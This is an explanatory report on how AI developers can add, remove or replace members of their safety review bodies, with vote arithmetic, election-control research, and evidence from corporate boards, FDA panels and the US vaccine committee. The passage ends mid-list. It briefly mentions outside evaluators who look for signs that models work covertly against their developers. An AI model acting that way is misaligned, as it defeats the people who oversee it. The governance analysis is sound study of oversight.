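# How AI developers can change the membership of safety review bodies, and what prevents it

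## What AI safety review bodies are and who appoints them

An AI safety review body is a board, committee, trust, panel or outside evaluator whose job is to judge a developer's safety decisions, such as whether a new model is ready for release. Companies that build the most capable AI systems (frontier models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often have several. Some consist of the company's own directors or employees, while others are separate organisations that work under contract or hold legal rights over the company.

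The appointing power over a safety review body is the right to choose its members, fill its vacancies or set its size. The company under review often holds this power, or held it when the body was set up. A company with this power can change the body's judgments by changing its members, without responding to the judgments themselves.

Government rules leave open much of what these bodies are and who appoints them. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The companies later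 agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a first committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company picks its own.

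The table gives the usual arrangement for six types of body. Individual companies depart from it, sometimes a long way.

| Review body | Who appoints and removes members | Who pays them | Who sets the size and can rewrite the charter | Force of its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Shareholders, or the holder of a special class of shares | The company | Shareholders and, within limits, the board itself | Binding on management |
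| Board committee | The board | The company | The board | Binding where the board has delegated the power |
| Management safety group | The chief executive or other senior managers | The company, as salary | Senior management | Advisory |
| Advisory panel | The company at first, sometimes the panel itself later | The company, directly or through a trust | Usually the company | Advisory, unless a contract makes it binding |
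| Independent trust | The founders or the company at first, then often the trustees | Usually the company | The trust agreement, which names who must consent to changes | Binding on the matters the agreement covers |
| Contracted evaluator or auditor | The company picks the firm, and the firm picks its staff, sometimes subject to the company's approval | Usually the company | Both sides, through the contract | Advisory |

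### Bodies inside the company

A board of directors sets a company's strategy and can dismiss its chief executive. Shareholders elect the board in an ordinary company, but the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial arm (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). That arm is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial arm's board, which weakens the separation between the two boards because these directors are largely overseeing themselves.

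Boards hand much of their detailed work to committees. The current example in AI safety is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, it can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, the board that creates a committee gives it its powers and can take them back. This committee's powers also rest on the memorandum, so they don't depend only on the board.

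A management safety group ranks lower, and executives choose its members. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards before a release. Its rules appear in an appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on severe risks. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the other members cannot outvote the chair. The appendix does not specify the number of seats or the grounds on which leadership may or may not remove a member early.

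The group makes recommendations. Leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model, and it may decide without the group's participation. According to the appendix, the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse leadership's decision afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a company post from November, uses similarly loose wording, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee.

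Who can change a review body's rules matters as well as who appoints its members. Proposed changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework go to the advisory group for a recommendation, and leadership then decides by the same process. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the group's terms may change. A companion document from May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The advisory group and several executives can propose amendments to this document, and the legal department manages the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but the document doesn't state that the committee must approve them first.

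### Bodies outside the company

Advisory panels are the loosest type of review body, because a company can usually set one up, choose its members and close it by its own decision. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council of cybersecurity specialists who would help its technical teams assess risks (Techzine, *OpenAI warns of cyber risks posed by new AI models*).

A company can give up some control over its safety review body. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) distinguish the first appointments to such a panel, which the company's directors or a special formation committee can make, from later ones. They argue that a panel is more independent if it fills its own vacancies, whereas a company that keeps making the appointments can steer the panel over time. A company that pays a panel directly can also use the payments as leverage, so they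 prefer indirect funding, as at Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust several years ahead, and the trust funds the board.

An independent trust can hold legal rights over a company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, appoints and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders control the vote on the other three and helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The trust has only indirect power over safety, through the directors it chooses, and Frazier found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring decisions about releasing a dangerous model to go to the board.

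Contracted evaluators and auditors examine a company's models or practices for a limited time. The terms overlap, but strictly speaking, an auditor checks something against criteria fixed beforehand, as an accounting firm checks a financial statement against an accounting standard, while an evaluator may explore more freely. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, which range from looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers to reviewing how OpenAI tests its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended).

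These organisations employ their own staff, but the client can still influence who does the review. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees the team may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for assessors who work inside a company, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors cannot stop a release. Their influence comes mostly from what they may publish, which the terms protect more firmly. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential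 material but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Binding and advisory decisions

A review body's decision is binding if the company has a legal duty to follow it, and advisory if executives may act against it.

Schuett and colleagues note that a contract can oblige a company to obey an outside board, but if the company disobeys, the worst legal consequence is usually liability under the contract. The board cannot force the company to act. A contract may also let the company's directors override the board, for instance if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make the decisions of a body inside the company binding. Rights written into a company's charter or attached to its shares are stronger than contractual rights, so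 a trust that elects directors has more power over the company than a panel that only has an agreement.

Advisers can still put pressure on a company by publishing their advice or resigning publicly, and employees and shareholders may support them. Replacing one member of a body whose decisions are binding may determine whether a model is released, whereas replacing an adviser can at most change the advice. A company that intends to ignore the advice has little need to replace advisers, but it may still want a favourable opinion to show to regulators, customers or its own directors.

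### Capture and the ways membership changes

A review body is captured when it serves the interests of those it is meant to check. This is a known risk in corporate auditing. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends that AI companies set up internal audit teams that report to the board and are independent of senior management, and it lists capture by senior management as a limitation.

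Capture does not require any change of members. A body may drift towards the company's view because the company pays it and supplies its information, or because its members want reappointment. Nor does a change of members amount to capture. The terms for the changes themselves are neutral:

- **Expansion** adds members to a body. Everyone already there keeps a seat, but each vote becomes a smaller share of the total.
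- **Contraction** removes members or leaves seats empty, so that the body shrinks. It can happen through inaction, when a term ends and nobody fills the vacancy.
- **Replacement** exchanges members while the number of seats stays the same.

Dissolving a body differs from these changes because it leaves no members to give a judgment. Bypassing a body keeps its members in place but makes the decision without them. One clause explicitly allows this at OpenAI by letting leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group. A company can also simply not ask the body. In 2022, the police-equipment maker Axon announced plans for drones armed with tasers without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members then resigned, so the bypass led to a contraction in its membership.

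### Ordinary reasons for a change

Most boards and committees change members from time to time, and would even if nobody stood to gain from it. A body may need expertise it lacks. The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* reported that OpenAI cited the growing importance of cybersecurity when the retired US general Paul Nakasone joined its board in June 2024. A body may also need more members to handle its workload, and Schuett and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a board with more cases should have more members. Conflicts of interest are another reason for changes. Schuett and colleagues hold that members must abstain when they have a conflict, and a member who often has to abstain is of little use to the body. On a small body, even one conflict matters a lot.

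Membership can also change when terms expire. OpenAI says its one-year terms allow for continuity through reappointment and fresh perspectives through new members. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, which they can renew twice.

A company that wanted a more compliant body could also cite any of these reasons, so the stated reason alone does little to show why the company made the change. Some details can be checked, such as whether the new member has the expertise the body lacked, whether the number of cases rose before the number of seats did, and whether the conflict of interest was known before the member cast an unwelcome vote.

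### Three questions for each case

The same three questions apply to every case, and answering one does not answer the others. A company may replace a critic out of annoyance, only for the successor to vote the same way. It may also add an expert in good faith and end up with a more lenient body.

1. **What changed in the membership?** This means who joined, who left, in what order, and who held the appointing power. Even these facts can be in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

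2. **What evidence is there of motive?** Internal messages, sworn testimony and court findings count for more than timing. A removal shortly after an unwelcome decision is a reason to look further, but terms also end at awkward moments. The company's own explanation belongs in the account, along with whatever supports or contradicts it.

3. **Did decisions change?** The best evidence would be a record of votes or recommendations on similar matters before and after. AI companies rarely publish one. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because so little has to be public. Where only the final release decision is visible, a body that approved a model after a change may have become more lenient, or it may have had a safer model in front of it.

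## How adding, removing or replacing members changes a vote

Suppose a review body has *n* members, of whom *b* would vote to block a release and the other *n* − *b* would allow it. The number of members a company would have to add, remove or replace to get the release approved depends on the voting rule. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume at first that everyone votes, sitting members keep their views, and every newcomer is friendly, meaning they support the release.

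### Majority votes

When blocking takes more than half of the votes, *b* blockers on a body of *n* members succeed as long as they outnumber the other members. Their lead is *b* − (*n* − *b*), or 2*b* − *n*. If the lead falls to zero, they hold exactly half of the votes and the block fails.

Each friendly newcomer cuts the lead by one, and so does each blocker who leaves. Swapping a blocker for a friendly member cuts it by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. The block therefore fails after any of these changes:

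- **Expansion:** 2*b* − *n* additions
- **Contraction:** 2*b* − *n* removals
- **Replacement:** *b* − *n*/2 replacements, rounded up

If seven members of a nine-member body would vote to block, they lead by five votes. Adding five members who would vote the other way leaves the blockers with 7 of 14 votes, and removing five blockers leaves them with 2 of 4. Replacing three blockers with members who would vote the other way leaves 4 of 9, but replacing only two leaves 5 of 9, which is still enough to block. A company can also combine these methods. Two replacements and one addition would leave the blockers with 5 of 10 votes.

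Replacing members takes the fewest changes and leaves the body the same size, but it requires the power to remove members as well as appoint them. Adding members takes more people, but a company can do it without the right to remove anyone. A board can also add seats to defend itself, as in the Blasius case, where directors added two seats before a shareholder could win a majority. On a small body, one change may be enough to alter the outcome. Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023, and replacing one of the four with his ally would have left only three votes for dismissal.

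Governments have used the same methods on courts. *Comparative Court-Packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2022) calls them expanding, emptying and swapping. In 1990 Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine, which gave him four seats to fill. If all four new judges sided with the government, it could lose only when all five earlier judges opposed it.

### Supermajorities and unanimity

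A supermajority is a required share of votes larger than half. If a release needs two thirds of the votes, it needs at least two supporters for every blocker. With *b* blockers among *n* voting members, the release is short by 2*b* − (*n* − *b*) supporters, or 3*b* − *n*. Adding a supporter reduces this shortfall by one. Removing a blocker reduces it by two, because the release no longer needs two supporters to offset that vote. Replacing a blocker with a supporter combines both changes and reduces it by three.

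If a release needs two thirds of the votes and three of the review body's five members oppose it, the developer could reach two thirds by adding four supporters (6 of 9 votes), removing two opponents (2 of 3), or replacing two opponents with supporters (4 of 5). Replacing only one opponent would give the release 3 of 5 votes, which is less than two thirds.

The table compares several rules for the two bodies.

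| Members and blockers | Voting rule | Additions | Removals | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 members, 7 blockers | Blocking needs more than half | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 members, 7 blockers | Release needs more than half | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 members, 7 blockers | Release needs two thirds | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 members, 7 blockers | Release needs everyone | Impossible | 7 | 7 |
| 5 members, 3 blockers | Blocking needs more than half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
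| 5 members, 3 blockers | Release needs more than half | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 members, 3 blockers | Release needs two thirds | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 members, 3 blockers | Release needs everyone | Impossible | 3 | 3 |

Raising the requirement for a release from a majority to two thirds doubles the number of members a developer must add to either body to win the vote, but it doesn't change the number it must remove. Each body has two supporters of the release, and two supporters win in a body of three under either rule. With more supporters, the higher threshold makes winning by removal slightly harder. If five of nine members oppose the release, the developer must remove two of them under a majority rule and three under a two-thirds rule.

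Under unanimity, the extreme case, adding members never gets a release approved, because the original objectors can still vote against it. Removing objectors works, and never takes more than *b* removals under any of these rules. A high threshold is therefore no substitute for protection from removal, such as a rule that members can lose their seats only for stated misconduct or incapacity. Unanimity may even make removal more tempting, since removing one person can be enough. It also lets one overcautious member block a safe release, so a company might reject it in good faith.

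A supermajority rule protects members who want to block a release only if the supermajority is needed to approve the release. If blocking needed two thirds of the vote instead, the developer could overcome the seven blockers on the body of nine by adding two supporters of the release (leaving 7 of 11 votes to block), replacing two blockers with supporters (5 of 9) or removing four blockers (3 of 5).

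### Ties, quorums and empty seats

A body's rules need a default for when it fails to reach a decision. A tie favours the company if a release goes ahead unless the body blocks it, but holds the model back if the release needs the body's approval. In the second case the company needs one more addition or removal, which is why the table has five additions in one row and six in the next. A chair with a casting vote can remove that difference, so the choice of chair is worth an extra vote when the other members divide evenly. These rules matter little where executives can decide without the body, as they can with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

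Removals can also end a tie without any new appointment. At the start of 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, a regulator with five seats, had three Democratic and two Republican members. The chair then resigned, leaving two of each. In March, President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats (*Trump v. Slaughter*, US Supreme Court, 2026). This ended the even party split, though members would not necessarily have voted along party lines in a particular case.

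A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to count. Suppose the earlier nine-member body, with seven blockers and two supporters, has a quorum of five. If a release requires approval, the company cannot get it just by removing members. Removing four blockers leaves three against the two supporters, and removing a fifth leaves too few members to approve anything. The company would also have to fill some of the empty seats.

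The same quorum helps the company if the absence of a valid vote counts as permission. The company can then prevent a valid vote by removing any five members, without knowing which of them are blockers. Supporters of the release could also prevent one by staying away. With five blockers, four supporters and a quorum of six, the blockers alone are too few for a valid vote. A quorum defined as a share of the *sitting* members offers less protection against removals, because it falls as the membership does.

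The effect of empty seats depends on whether the rules count a majority of votes cast, of sitting members or of all seats. Suppose seven members of a nine-seat body want to block a release and two support it. If blocking needs a majority of votes cast or of sitting members, the company must remove five of the seven to defeat them. If it needs a majority of all nine seats, removing three is enough, because each empty seat works like a vote against blocking. If a *release* needs five of the nine seats, removals achieve nothing until the company fills three of the vacancies with supporters.

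The effect of an abstention also depends on whether the voting rule counts all members or only the votes cast. Chinese company law requires a majority of "for" votes to pass a board proposal, so an abstention has much the same effect as a vote against. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) therefore count both as dissent in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*. Where only the votes cast count, persuading an opponent of a proposal to abstain has the same effect as removing that person for one meeting.

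### The formal study of controlling elections

Computer scientists study these methods as "control" of elections. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987; published 1992) describes a chairman who knows how everyone will vote and wants a favourite candidate to win. The chairman cannot change anyone's preferences but can add, delete or divide up either the voters or the candidates. The paper assumes complete knowledge because, if planning is hard even then, it should be at least as hard for someone who knows less.

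They measure difficulty by how much computation the chairman needs to find out whether a plan will work. A voting system is "vulnerable" to a type of control if a fast method always gives the answer. It is "resistant" if the problem is NP-complete, one of a large family of problems that no known method always solves quickly.

Plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, is vulnerable to adding and deleting voters. Each voter supports one candidate, so a chairman trying to change the result only has to count the "good" and "bad" voters. Condorcet voting, which elects the candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head, is resistant because each voter affects several of those contests at once. But when there are only two options, such as releasing a model or holding it back, both systems are the same as majority voting, and the chairman can easily work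 out which voters to add or delete.

Voting on more options would give a small review body little extra protection. Bartholdi and colleagues stress that their results concern the worst cases in large elections, and that any problem of limited size is technically easy. They thought someone with pencil and paper might still struggle to control even a committee vote, but a computer program can check every subset of a nine-member body, since there are only 512.

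The same paper covers a method that leaves the overall membership alone, namely splitting voters into two committees. Each committee nominates an option, and then everyone chooses between the two nominees. Plurality voting is vulnerable to this too. Suppose that nine members have three options:

- Four members want to hold the model back.
- Three want a full release, with a limited release as their second choice.
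- Two want a limited release, with a full release as their second choice.

In a single plurality vote, holding the model back wins with four of the nine votes. If the three supporters of a full release form one committee and the other six members form a second, the committees nominate a full release and holding back, and a full release wins the final vote by five to four. If the first committee instead has the two supporters of a limited release and one supporter of a full release, a limited release wins by five to four. The same nine people can reach three different decisions, depending on who assigns them to committees.

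Loreggia, Narodytska and colleagues later also studied replacement under several voting systems, in *Controlling Elections by Replacing Candidates or Votes* (2015). *Insight into Voting Problem Complexity Using Randomized Classes* (2022) formally defines the problem for voters as whether the chair can make a preferred candidate win by swapping at most *k* current voters for the same number from a pool of outsiders.

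The simple formulas assume an unlimited supply of friendly newcomers. In practice, the pool a company can choose from may be limited to people with certain qualifications or to another organisation's list. If a body of nine has seven blockers and the list contains only two supporters of the release, the company cannot make three friendly replacements. It could still combine two replacements with one removal, if the rules let it leave a seat empty. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, studied such combinations and found that a chair can still plan them efficiently under a number of voting systems.

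A company can change who votes without changing a body's formal membership. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025), which deals with parliamentary voting procedures, interprets deleting voters as persuading them to abstain, and adding voters as persuading likely abstainers to take part. Scheduling a vote when a known objector is travelling would have the same effect as persuading that person to abstain.

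### When a larger body decides better

There is also an honest case for expansion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces it to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published the first such theorem in 1785. The theorem covers a majority vote between two options. It assumes that each member is more likely than not to choose correctly and that members' errors are independent of one another. If all members have the same probability *p* of being right, and *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is:

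P(*n*) = the sum, over every whole number *k* greater than *n*/2, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. When *p* is 0.6, one member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five members 68%, of nine 73% and of fifteen 79%. When *p* is below one half, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. If each member is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right 27% of the time.

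The gains disappear when newcomers follow the company's wishes instead of making their own judgments. If nine independent members are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them will vote to block a model that is too dangerous about 73% of the time. If the company adds six members who always vote for release, blocking takes eight of fifteen votes, so at least eight of the original nine must vote to block. The chance of that is about 7%. Adding six independent members as competent as the original nine would instead have raised the chance of blocking to 79%. The body with six members who always vote for release almost always approves safe models, so a company that looked only at those cases might believe it had improved the process.

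Independence is hard to achieve even without pressure from the company. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, a detailed briefing on a model's test results may make every member of a review body better informed, but if the tests missed a dangerous ability, all the members may make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups can be more reliable, but they reject the conclusion of many jury theorems that huge groups are infallible, because it rests on unjustified assumptions.

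Jury theorems also assume that one option is objectively correct, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out. That assumption fits a factual question, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. It fits less well when members agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. There may then be no correct answer to find, though adding members may still make the body more representative.

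### Voting under the threat of removal

The prospect of losing a seat may change how members vote before anyone is removed. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" from that person. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court overruled that decision and let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. It held that the influence created by the power to remove officials is what keeps people who exercise the president's power accountable to him. Both rulings concern the U.S. Constitution, so neither governs a private company's review body, but a company that can remove reviewers can likewise use that power to dismiss a negligent reviewer or put pressure on a diligent one.

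*A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, 2012) models how fear of retaliation affects a board's vote on whether to dismiss its chief executive. Each director owns shares and receives private information about whether the chief executive is competent. If the vote fails, she can punish those who voted against her, for instance by not nominating them again. Directors would vote according to their information if they did not face this threat, but the threat can lead a board to keep a bad chief executive even though most directors privately doubt her, because each fears being in a losing minority.

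The same calculation applies to a safety vote. A member's vote to block matters only if it is decisive, and it harms the member if the block fails anyway. Suppose the vote has a 20% chance of being decisive and the block has a 50% chance of failing. A member who weighs only these two outcomes will vote to block if they value stopping the release more than 2.5 times as much as avoiding the personal harm of a failed objection. Members who expect their colleagues to give in have even more reason to give in themselves.

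In the model, a larger board has more information but finds it harder to coordinate, because a successful vote needs more people. Good public news about the chief executive can make coordination harder still, because directors with private doubts then expect less support from the others. Favourable published test results might have the same effect on a review body. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu say that their reasoning extends to other yes-or-no decisions, provided that dissenters suffer less if they win than if they lose. Allowing directors to talk before the vote does not solve the coordination problem if communicating credibly is burdensome enough.

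Data from China fit part of this theory. Since 2004, listed companies there have had to disclose how each independent director votes, and these directors can serve at most two three-year terms. Jiang and colleagues collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 that had at least one dissenting vote. Companies reappointed 44.6% of the dissenters, compared with 55.6% of those who did not dissent. Among directors voting on the same proposal, those in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second, who could not seek another term (an odds ratio of about 0.8).

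Second-term directors still objected more often after the researchers accounted for time in the industry, so the difference does not seem to be due just to experience. This result compares directors on the same board. Across different boards, first-term directors were slightly more likely to dissent, perhaps because managers avoid making dubious proposals to directors who seem ready to resist them. Directors who dissented later gained more seats at other companies, and directors with strong outside reputations were more willing to object. Reviewers of AI systems who have good prospects elsewhere may likewise have less to fear from losing one position, though Chinese company boards are only a rough guide to them.

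A threat can change a vote substantially, because a blocker who switches sides has the same effect as a blocker replaced by a supporter. In the body of nine with seven blockers, one removal that frightens two others into switching leaves four blockers among eight members. The blockers then hold half the votes, as they would after five removals. A removal may also anger the remaining members and harden their opposition. However, blockers who resign in protest reduce their own side's votes, and one removal followed by four such resignations also leaves the blockers with only half the votes.

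The company may not need to remove anyone. If three of the seven members who would block switch sides because they want another term, the block fails by four votes to five. This can happen without any change in membership, so unchanged membership is weak evidence that the body is independent.

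## What statistics on boards and expert panels show

Voting arithmetic shows how many members a company would have to change, but not whether such changes alter decisions in practice. Nearly all the evidence on whether they do comes from outside AI. Listed companies must report who sits on their boards, and US medical panels vote in public, so researchers can compare membership with decisions.

### Directors who joined after the chief executive

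*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measures the share of a company's directors who are "co-opted", meaning that they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Chief executives at least approve the list of candidates, and shareholders almost always elect everyone on it, so co-opted directors may feel some loyalty to the chief executive.

The sample covers the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small listed US companies, from 1996 to 2010, and contains nearly 19,000 company-years. The average board had about ten members. About 69% of directors were formally independent, meaning they neither worked for the company nor had other close ties to it, but 47% were co-opted. The two measures were almost uncorrelated.

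Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain the results. They also used a 2002 rule change to try to isolate the effect of co-option. The table shows what happened when the co-opted share of a board rose by 0.32 (one standard deviation), or about three directors on a board of ten.

| Outcome | Change with a higher co-opted share | Estimate from the 2002 rule change |
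|---|---|---|
| How strongly poor share returns predict the chief executive's dismissal | Weaker by almost two thirds | Same direction, borderline significance |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year | Same direction, clearly significant |
| How much the chief executive's wealth depends on the share price | 12% lower, not significant | Not significant |
| Capital investment | 3% higher | Same direction, not significant |

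The result on dismissals is the most striking, but it rests on a rough measure. Companies often present dismissals as voluntary, so the researchers counted every chief executive's departure before the age of 60 as forced. The link between dismissal and performance was weaker at companies with co-opted boards, but these boards did not dismiss fewer chief executives overall. In the same regression, when share returns matched the market, early departures were more common at companies where a higher share of the board was co-opted.

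Formal independence made little difference among co-opted directors. Those who counted as independent showed the same pattern as the rest and accounted for most of the overall result. Boards with more independent directors from before the chief executive's time paid the chief executive less and responded more strongly to poor returns. The longer a chief executive stays, the larger the co-opted share of the board becomes, while the independent share remains at around 69%, so a board's published independence may not reflect the change.

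The main threat to these results is that something else may explain both the membership and the decisions. A successful chief executive, for example, might gain influence over appointments and also earn more. The 2002 rule change helps with this problem because it raised the co-opted share for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's success. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require a majority of independent directors, and companies that fell short added new ones.

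But the estimates from this test are imprecise. The pay estimate implies that a chief executive's pay would more than double if the board went from having no co-opted directors to being fully co-opted, so it is better evidence that pay rises than of how much it rises. The method also assumes that the other corporate reforms of 2002 affected both groups of companies equally. Coles and colleagues checked whether the chief executive's length of service or the inexperience of new directors could instead explain the main results, and found that neither did.

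A later study, *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, also found that pay and dismissals depended less on performance at companies with more co-opted independent directors. But it linked co-opted boards to more innovation, which it attributed to managers taking useful risks when one failure is less likely to cost them their job. Coles and colleagues could not tell whether the extra investment they found harmed shareholders. Tolerating risk may serve shareholders well, but a safety review body exists partly to stop risks that executives want to take.

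Coles and colleagues also cite research showing that powerful chief executives shifted the weight in their pay contracts towards whichever performance measures were going well. A safety body friendly to the developer could similarly give the most weight to the tests a model had passed.

### Chief executives who help choose directors

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied an earlier step, the choice of candidates. Using data from 1994 to 1996, they compared US companies where the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or where no such committee existed, with companies whose nominating committee did not include the chief executive.

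Companies whose chief executive was involved in choosing directors appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" outsiders, who don't work for the company but have conflicts of interest. When these companies appointed an independent director, their share price reacted less favourably than at other companies. In the working-paper version, Shivdasani and Yermack also report that such directors were more likely to sit on many other boards, which may leave them little time for each.

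These findings show who got the seats and what investors thought of them, but not how the new directors voted. The cause is also uncertain, because a chief executive with enough power to join the nominating committee may have other ways to influence a board, and would keep them if removed from the committee. Stock exchanges reduced chief executives' direct role in nominations after 2002, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

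### What happens to directors who dissent

Jiang and colleagues found a lower reappointment rate for dissenting directors in China, but some of those directors may not have wanted another term because they objected to how the company was run. The voting records also leave out objections that directors raised privately and managers settled before a vote.

Ma and Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, also used Chinese data. They found that independent directors tended to dissent after the chair who had appointed them had left the board, and shortly before their own departure, when they had less to lose. These findings fit the research on co-opted boards. Loyalty to the former chair could explain the first finding, but so could worse proposals from the new chair.

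### Financial ties on drug committees

Committees of outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve new drugs. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared how 1,379 committee members voted from 1997 to 2011 with the financial interests they had declared.

Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, a member with ties only to that company would have about a 60% chance. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties. Members who served on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds of voting in its favour, which would correspond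 to a chance of 83% rather than 50%.

These figures do not show that money changed anyone's vote. Drug companies have good reason to hire experts who already think well of their products, so the favourable opinion may have come before the payment. Either way, excluding members the company has paid would make a committee less favourable to the company, though the committee might also lose people who know the drug well.

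Conflict-of-interest rules can also miss indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has tried to limit conflicts among its scientific members but has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organisations receive money from drug companies. An academic on an AI safety panel could have a similar tie if their laboratory depends on a developer's grants.

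### The replacement of the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Most private health plans must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members on 9 June 2025, according to the federal judge's ruling in the resulting lawsuit (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

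Kennedy named eight successors two days later. One withdrew after a review of financial holdings, which left seven for the first meeting (BioSpace, *First Meeting of New ACIP Committee Touches on RSV, Thimerosal, mRNA Vaccines*, 2025). The new committee was therefore smaller than the one it replaced. Kennedy later appointed more members, and the committee had 15 by March 2026.

Kennedy said his reason was to restore public trust in vaccines. He called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, arguing that this reason was a pretext for appointing people who shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines. Murphy did not rule on Kennedy's motive.

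At their first meeting, the new members still voted 6–0, with one abstention, to recommend annual flu vaccination from the age of six months, and 5–2 to recommend a new antibody that protects babies from RSV, a respiratory virus. They also voted 5–1 against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative, according to Advisory Board (2025). CIDRAP's *CDC vaccine panel recommends avoiding thimerosal in flu vaccines* reports that anti-vaccine groups had long campaigned against thimerosal.

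Three other recommendations changed more clearly:

- **COVID-19:** In June 2024 the old committee had recommended that season's vaccine for everyone aged six months and over, as minutes from the CDC (2025) record. In September 2025 the new one left the choice to individual patients and their doctors.
- **MMRV:** This combined vaccine protects against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The committee's recommendations on it dated from 2009, according to the September minutes from the CDC (2025). The new members narrowed them by 8–3 with one abstention, as ABC News' *CDC advisers vote to restrict MMRV vaccine options for younger children* (2025) reported.
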